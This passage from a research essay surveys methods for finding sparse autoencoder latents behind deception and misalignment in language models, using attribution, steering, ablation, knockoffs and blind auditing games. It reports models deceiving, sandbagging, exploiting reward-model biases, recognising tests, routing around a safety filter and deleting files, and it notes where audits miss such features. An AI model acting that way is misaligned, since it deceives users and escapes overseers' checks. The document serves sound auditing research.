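They compared the top 100 latents by estimated effect with the top 100 by activation difference, steering with each latent separately. They did this for emergent misalignment, using 35 pairs of responses, and for a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs inappropriately, using 148 pairs. In both cases, more of the latents chosen by estimated effect could change the behaviour, and the average change was larger. Since the lists were equally long, some effective latents must have been missing from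 the top 100 by activation difference.

The same latent came first in both cases and was the strongest tested. Amplifying it increased misalignment by 53 per cent and inappropriate endorsement by 40 per cent. GPT-5 described the texts that activate it as long-form political argument, another label that someone searching for misbehaviour would probably overlook.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing note that this score, like other gradient scores, is unreliable where the output's response is flat or bends sharply. Averaging signed effects can also hide a latent whose effect changes direction between prompts. Their formula avoids one problem of ordinary attribution patching. It uses the activation's projection on d instead of the latent's own value, so a latent that isn't firing can still get a score.

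Researchers can also choose attention heads by their estimated effect. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) put four reasoning models in five situations where they could gain by deceiving someone, such as selling a faulty car or bluffing at cards, without telling them to deceive. They cut off each written chain of reasoning after a given sentence, sampled 50 continuations and counted how many ended in deception. If adding one more sentence raised that share by over 30 percentage points, they treated that sentence as the point where the model committed to deception.

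They then used attribution patching to select fewer than 10 per cent of the attention heads in one situation. Patching those heads also reduced commitment to deception in the other situations, whereas classifiers based on wording transferred poorly. Working sentence by sentence avoids the dilution from averaging over a whole conversation. However, only 16 to 58 per cent of deceptive chains, depending on the model, had such an abrupt turning point, so the method could miss heads that matter only when a model drifts gradually into deception. Some behaviour labelled deceptive may also have been accidental. In a maze game, any advice that was not on a shortest route counted as deceptive, and a small model can give bad directions by mistake.

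### Latents in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, described a search through the model's latents before its release. The team compared the model early in post-training, the training that follows pre-training, with the final model. For each of several test sets, it ranked latents by how much their average activation per token increased.

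Latents for fake or suspicious content, fictional content and machine-generated text were among the ten that increased most on tests designed to tempt the model into misbehaving. This suggested that the model increasingly recognised such tests as artificial. Anthropic chose four latents from these top-ten lists and six more for other reasons, such as firing when the model said it was being tested. It also made four directions from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

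The team then steered against each of the 14 directions on 100 prompts. Without steering, the model never misbehaved, and more than 80 per cent of the time it mentioned being tested. Steering against any of the directions reduced these mentions. For some directions it also led to misaligned actions, usually on 1 to 5 per cent of prompts and at most on 8 to 9 per cent. Steering with ten random latents reduced the mentions less and never produced a misaligned action. In scenarios about financial crime, the same kind of steering produced no misaligned actions.

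Steering against each of the six additional latents affected how often the model mentioned being tested, but none of their labels appears in the published top-ten lists. The lists therefore left out some latents that influence this behaviour. A small effect could also go undetected in the steering test. If steering raised the true rate of misaligned actions to 1 per cent, there would be a 37 per cent chance of seeing none in 100 prompts.

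Association with the behaviour would also have been a weak guide. In 1,000 samples from the earlier version of the model, the four latents from the ranking predicted misaligned actions only slightly better than chance when the model did not mention a test.

The search found no latents related to deception or secrecy, which Anthropic reports as mildly reassuring but "far from airtight". A ranking of changes would miss a deception latent that was equally active at both stages. It would also miss one that fires on a few important tokens of a long transcript, because averaging would make its increase look small.

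For its 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic started from a list of concepts, including deception, reward hacking and awareness of being evaluated. An automated process wrote contrasting texts for each concept and used them to find matching latents. The team then took each latent's highest activation in a training transcript and flagged the transcript if that value was in the top 1 per cent of a reference set. Using the maximum preserves short bursts that an average would dilute. But someone has to think of the concept first, and the method would miss two latents that matter only together if neither was unusually active.

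These latents did fire during misbehaviour, unlike most of the labelled latents that DeLeeuw and colleagues checked in Gemma 2. A "strategic manipulation" latent fired as the model searched a file system for its scoring criteria. In another case, after a safety filter blocked a dangerous setting, the model planned to leave a gap where the user could add the setting later. Latents for secrecy and evasion fired, although the text mentioned neither. A natural-language reading of the activations suggested that the model regarded the workaround as legitimate, so even when a well-chosen concealment latent fires, it does not establish an intention to deceive.

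Anthropic also used steering to test how latents and other directions affected destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. It chose the latents because their interpretations seemed relevant, and in some investigations it also used gradient estimates. Latents that represented an action as a transgression made the action more likely in some contexts and less likely in others, apparently by making the model more aware of the risk. Correlations and average effects can miss effects that change sign in this way. Directions for emotions had more consistent effects. Those for feeling peaceful or relaxed made destructive actions more likely, and those for frustration or paranoia made them less likely, which is not what a search for danger would suggest.

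Two later cards also report what models represent internally but don't state. According to Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware, while taking some reckless actions, that they are transgressive. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5, from the same month, reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish evaluations from real use, although this has so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

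All these audits found latents that change behaviour, and some found latents that an earlier list had missed, but none can give a miss rate. To estimate one, a team would have to test a large random sample of the latents it left out. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit tested ten random latents and found no misaligned actions with any of them. Even if each result is taken at face value, this shows only that, with 95 per cent confidence, fewer than about 26 per cent of latents would produce such actions under the same steering. Latents in that dictionary are numbered past a million, so more than 250,000 could still have this effect.

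## Designing a search that can find such features

The misses described so far have different causes, so no single ranking or test can find them all. A more thorough search would gather varied prompts that provoke the behaviour, take a shortlist from several rankings and intervene on each latent in it. It would then test pairs and groups within the shortlist and repeat the process with the strongest latents removed. The compute estimates below are for a dictionary of 16,384 latents, a shortlist of 200 and 1,000 prompts. They apply when one forward pass is enough to measure the behaviour, for example by comparing the probabilities of an honest and a deceptive answer. Sampling a new reply for every test would take far longer.

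### Prompts and the shortlist

The prompts should vary the subject, the wording, the supposed user and the model's reason to deceive. Each deceptive case also needs a closely matched honest one, or the rankings will favour latents that track the topic rather than the deception. Even a varied set of prompts can miss a narrow behaviour. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), five prompting techniques never detected a planted secret loyalty until the auditors knew whom the model served, and knowing the condition that activates the loyalty was not enough. If a clean version of the model exists, comparing the two can suggest prompts to try.

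The auditor then ranks every latent by several scores and takes the top 40 from each list, for example:

- the difference of means, which can pick up rare latents that fire strongly
- the firing-frequency contrast, which can pick up common latents that fire weakly
- the latent's contribution to a probe's output, including its activation
- a gradient estimate of its effect, averaged by absolute size
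- the correlation between the squares of the activation and the output, if the output is graded

Where the lists overlap, lower-ranked latents can fill the freed slots. Computing the scores within groups of similar prompts can reveal rarer causes.

Forty places per list is not many, since a cut-off of 100 would have missed six of OpenAI's ten misalignment latents. The union of the lists also misses any feature that has no latent and any latent that scores low on every list, such as an input to a balanced XOR with a yes/no label.

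### Interventions on single latents, pairs and groups

The auditor ablates each shortlisted latent on the prompts where it is active, records the absolute size of each change, and steers with the latent on prompts where it is inactive. For latents outside the shortlist, the auditor can use the curvature correction to identify which gradient estimates need an exact check.

A latent that has no effect when ablated alone should stay on the list, because another latent may be able to replace it. A pair test can detect this. Let E be the drop in the output after an ablation. Then

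interaction of i and j = E(i and j) − E(i) − E(j)

For an OR, the separate drops are 0 and the joint drop is 1, so the interaction is 1. For an AND, all three drops are 1 and the interaction is −1.

A shortlist of 200 features has 19,900 pairs (200 × 199 / 2). The auditor can reduce the work by testing groups first. For example, they could divide the list into 20 groups of ten, ablate each of the 190 pairs of groups, and test individual pairs only where the joint effect differs from the sum of the two groups' separate effects. This could still miss interactions of opposite sign that cancel within a pair of groups. The 900 pairs of features that share a group need separate tests.

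The next step is to remove the strongest latents and repeat the rankings and single ablations. Latents whose effects grow after this removal are candidate backups, as in conditional co-ablation. The auditor should check that the model still performs unrelated tasks, since damage to the model can make irrelevant latents look important.

| Step | Forward or backward passes | Misses it can recover | Misses it can't recover |
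|---|---|---|---|
| Run varied prompts | 1,000 | Features active only in the contexts tried | Features behind a trigger nobody guessed |
| Combine rankings | About 3,000 | Latents that one score underrates | Latents that score low on every list; features with no latent |
| Ablate single latents | 200,000 | Gated or sign-changing latents on the list | Latents that another latent can replace |
| Ablate pairs | 19.9 million | Two latents that can replace each other | Larger groups; pairs with a member outside the list |
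| Remove the strongest and repeat | About 203,000 per round, without pairs | Backups for the latents removed | Backups for latents not yet found |

At an assumed 100 prompts per second, the single ablations take about half an hour and the pairs take 2.3 days. Skipping prompts where a latent is inactive greatly reduces this time. If each latent is active on a tenth of the prompts, independently of the others, both latents in a pair are active on one prompt in a hundred, and the pair tests need only about 199,000 passes.

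With a dictionary this small, the auditor could ablate every latent one at a time. That would take at most 16.4 million passes, or about two days, and the auditor would no longer need the cut-off to find latents that act alone. The same search would take 116 days with a million latents. Testing all 134 million pairs in the smaller dictionary would take more than 42 years.

Two other checks need only about 1,000 passes each. Before the search, the auditor can replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions. If the behaviour disappears, the SAE has lost something the behaviour depends on. After the search, the auditor can simultaneously ablate all the latents found. If the behaviour persists, the search has missed something, though the list may still be incomplete even if the behaviour disappears.

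All these figures are for one layer. A feature may have a separate latent in each layer, which adds many connections to test. Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *SCALAR*, rank the connections between two layers' latents by integrated gradients, cut the weakest and measure how much the output changes. They also trained "staircase" SAEs, in which each layer can reuse the latents of earlier layers. In a toy model, this improved the score relative to the number of possible connections by about 60 per cent. But staircase SAEs have larger dictionaries, and so more possible connections. In one test, their absolute scores were worse in three of the four layers, so it isn't clear the design would reduce the work of an audit.

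### Learning which components to keep

Searching pairs of latents still misses effects that need three or more. Testing every subset is impossible, because 200 latents have about 10⁶⁰ subsets. Mask learning instead uses gradient descent to find a set of components that preserves the behaviour when the others take their values from a contrasting prompt.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, give each component a score sᵢ, initially zero. At each training step, they draw a random budget k and compute a mask

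αᵢ = σ(sᵢ + cₖ), with cₖ chosen so that Σᵢ αᵢ = k

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At αᵢ = 1 the component has its normal value, at 0 it has its value from the contrasting prompt, and in between it has a mixture of the two. The method runs the model with this mask, measures how well the model's original answer is preserved, and adjusts the scores to improve the result. Because k changes at every step, the same scores have to work for small and large sets, so they give a single ranking in which each larger set contains the smaller ones.

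The method came first on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The score is the area under a curve of how much of the original logit gap remains as the set of kept components grows. It can far exceed 1 because leaving out components that oppose the answer can make the gap larger than in the intact model, so it doesn't measure how completely a method finds the components that matter. On a second measure, which rewards small sets that still give the right answer, the method was ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the type of component. The tests included SAE latents in Llama-3.1-8B.

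Joint training should help with AND gates, because a partly open mask lets each input affect the output while the other is partly present. It is less suited to finding backups. If either of two latents is enough to produce the behaviour, a small set needs only one, and the other can rank low, so an auditor should repeat the training after removing the top latents. Latents that suppress the behaviour should also end up near the bottom, so the auditor should examine both ends of the ranking.

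### Dictionaries that include products

An ordinary SAE adds up the contributions of its latents. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, add terms for pairs and triples:

h ≈ b + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ + Σᵢⱼ zᵢzⱼeᵢⱼ + terms for triples

Here eᵢⱼ is a direction that appears only when latents i and j are both active. Storing a separate direction for every pair would take too much memory, so the method builds them all from a small shared set. In GPT-2 Small, this adds about 3 per cent to the size of the SAE. One learned product combines a latent for "star" with one for "coffee" and appears in text about Starbucks.

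Across four language models and three types of SAE, the new dictionaries raised the average F1 of classifiers that use a single latent by about 8 percentage points, with similar reconstruction error. The gain ranged from less than 1 point in one Gemma-2-2B comparison to about 12 in GPT-2 Small. The strength of a learned interaction was almost uncorrelated with how often the two latents fired together (r = 0.06), so searching for strong interactions could find pairs that would be missed by counting co-occurrences.

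Such a list would also be much shorter than the full set of pairs. Among the 10,000 most active latents, about 292,000 of 50 million pairs had a non-negligible interaction. Koromilas and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate 70,000 pairs for how well each combination matched the concept its two parts suggested, and 12 per cent scored above 0.9. An auditor could test the strong pairs by ablation, even if neither latent ranks high alone.

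The products describe how latents combine to form an activation, not how they combine to affect the output. Two latents can combine purely by addition in one layer and still act as an AND in a later one. The steering experiment doesn't test the learned interaction, because it added the two latents' ordinary directions, dᵢ + dⱼ, and left out the product term. It improved the rank of the intended word on 71 per cent of prompts, but this is evidence only about the separate directions.

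### What knockoffs control

Model-X knockoffs are a statistical method for limiting false alarms when many variables compete. For each latent, the researcher generates an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other latents but no information about the label beyond what the real latents provide. A regression then receives both the real latents and the copies. With βᵢ and β̃ᵢ as the weights of latent i and its copy, the statistic is

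Wᵢ = |βᵢ| − |β̃ᵢ|

A latent with no association of its own is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of large negative values therefore gives an estimate of how many large positive values are due to chance. The method selects latents with Wᵢ ≥ t, where t is the smallest threshold for which

(1 + number with Wᵢ ≤ −t) / (number with Wᵢ ≥ t) ≤ q

If the method's assumptions hold, the expected share of false alarms among the selected latents is at most q.

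*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied knockoffs to positive and negative film reviews in Pythia-70M. With q = 0.1, the method selected 129 of 512 latents, and Enkhbayar concludes that about 25 per cent of the latents carried relevant information. Knockoffs control false alarms but not misses, so a latent below the threshold may still carry information. Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75 per cent carried no relevant information therefore doesn't follow.

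The published results suggest that the selection missed some latents with a real association. Of the 512 latents, 332 beat their copies and at most 180 lost. Latents with no association should win about as often as they lose, so chance accounts for only about 180 of the wins. That leaves about 150 latents with a real association, more than the 129 selected.

Enkhbayar tested only the 512 most active of 32,768 latents, so most of the possible misses were excluded before selection began. Two of the ten strongest selections fired on 5 to 7 per cent of the reviews, so rarer latents outside the 512 could also matter. The guarantee depends on knowing the joint distribution of the latents, which Enkhbayar approximated as normal even though SAE latents are often exactly zero. Testing whether a selected latent affects the model's output still requires an intervention.

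### How often blind audits succeed

In a blind audit, one team plants a behaviour in a model and another looks for it without knowing what it is. The result is the nearest thing to a measured success rate, but it can't give a miss rate for latents because it measures the whole investigation.

In 2025, Anthropic ran an auditing game on a model with a hidden objective. Hoffend analysed an open Llama copy of that model. The original model's training documents described 52 invented biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and it learned to exploit 47 of them without revealing that it did so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective. The teams' methods included SAEs, searching the training data and sampling text that the model wrote in the user's role. With only four teams, the 95 per cent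 confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19 to 99 per cent.

Language model agents can repeat the game many times. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved it in 13 per cent of single runs. Pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised this to 42 per cent. Interpretability and searching the training data were both key to success. Anthropic had also used the game to develop the agent, so these rates may overstate how well it would do on new cases.

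The SAE's training data mattered a great deal in this game. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the earlier agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the planted documents and failed with one trained without them. In their own similar audit, an SAE trained on generic text did not reliably improve success in any configuration. It had latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them.

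Agents found the objective with a natural language autoencoder, even without access to the training data. This tool uses one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. It began as a copy of the audited model, so it may have retained information from the planted documents that the SAE lacked. The result also depended on the layer, as descriptions from a version trained on activations from a layer two-thirds of the way through the model did not mention reward models.

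An ordinary SAE may still contain a useful latent. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), one of the 20 most active latents fired when a Llama model exploited several unrelated biases. In the original Llama, the same latent fired mainly on technical and scientific text, so its usual meaning gave little hint of its role. The researchers knew what they had planted and were unsure whether the latent would have helped a team that did not know.

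*AuditBench* covers more behaviours, with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B made by planting 14 behaviours in four ways each. The behaviours include flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving positive feedback only to Anthropic researchers. All 56 models were trained not to admit to their planted behaviour. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

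| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text, with varied prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with varied prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply the auditor has started, with varied prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

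SAEs provided little benefit for any of the four kinds of training. They did help in one case, a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. With one method of planting this behaviour, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 of 16 with the SAE, and 15 of 16 with each of two tools that generate varied prompts. For a model that cheats on coding tests, the SAE showed relevant latents for programming-contest formats, but the agent did not work out what the model was doing.

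This is good evidence for varying the prompts, but a weak test of a full latent search. The SAE tool took the 50 strongest latents at each token on 50 generic prompts, then kept the tokens whose latents shared a theme. It did not compare prompts with and without the behaviour, and the agent could not ablate pairs.

Blind audits can also produce many false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a team to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming. The team classified one model correctly at first, and two after it was allowed to train the models. Linear probes gave some useful signals, but harmless quirks also triggered them. The researchers tried SAEs only after the answers were known, and they warn that success at that stage is not strong evidence that a blind team would have succeeded.

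### Estimating recall with planted features

An auditor can measure a search's recall, the share of relevant features it finds, by having another team plant features in copies of the model without telling the search team what was planted. A planted feature counts as found only if the search identifies latents whose ablation changes the planted behaviour.

Suppose the search finds all 30 planted features. If its true miss rate is m and the features are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − m)³⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives the 95 per cent upper bound:

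m = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

If the search finds all 30 features, its miss rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent. If it finds 27, that upper bound rises to about 24 per cent. Getting the bound below 1 per cent requires testing 299 features with no misses.

The bound applies only to features like those planted. Testing the search on thirty simple features does not show whether it can find triggers that need two conditions, so the set should include thresholds, gates, backups and rare triggers. If the set has ten features of each of three kinds and the search finds them all, the bound for each kind is 26 per cent. Planting one behaviour in several models does not give the same information as planting new behaviours. The 56 models in *AuditBench*, for example, contain only 14 behaviours.

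Planted features may also be too easy to find. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, while a behaviour that emerges during ordinary training may be more diffuse.

Sampling latents outside the shortlist avoids this problem because it tests the model's own latents. If none of 300 random latents affects the behaviour, the upper bound on the share of latents outside the shortlist that do is about 1 per cent, which still allows about 160 of the 16,184. Sampling also tests only the effects of individual latents in the dictionary, so it complements planted features but can't replace them.

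### What a negative result should disclose

"No deception feature found" could mean that the search tested every latent on thousands of varied prompts, or that a keyword search returned nothing. A report can avoid this ambiguity by stating a narrower result, such as "no single latent or pair in our shortlist changed the rate of false answers by 2 percentage points or more on these 1,000 prompts". It should also disclose:

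- how it defined deception, which contexts the prompts covered and how often the model deceived in them
- which layers and dictionaries it searched, and whether the behaviour survived when SAE reconstructions replaced the activations
- which scores it used, how it combined activations across tokens and where it set each cut-off
- which interventions it made, the smallest effect it could detect, and whether it tested latents singly, in pairs or in groups
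- whether the behaviour persisted after it ablated all the latents it had found
- how many planted features of each kind it found, with the upper bound on the miss rate

The report should also present evidence from the model's internals separately from evidence that anyone could get by reading its replies. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Would This Change Your Answer?* by asking agents whether a particular edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with an SAE, a natural language autoencoder or another tool that reads activations did no better than agents that saw only the transcript. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, so the tools may be more useful for detecting deception. But an auditor who cites the tools' output as evidence about deception should run the same investigation without them and report both results.
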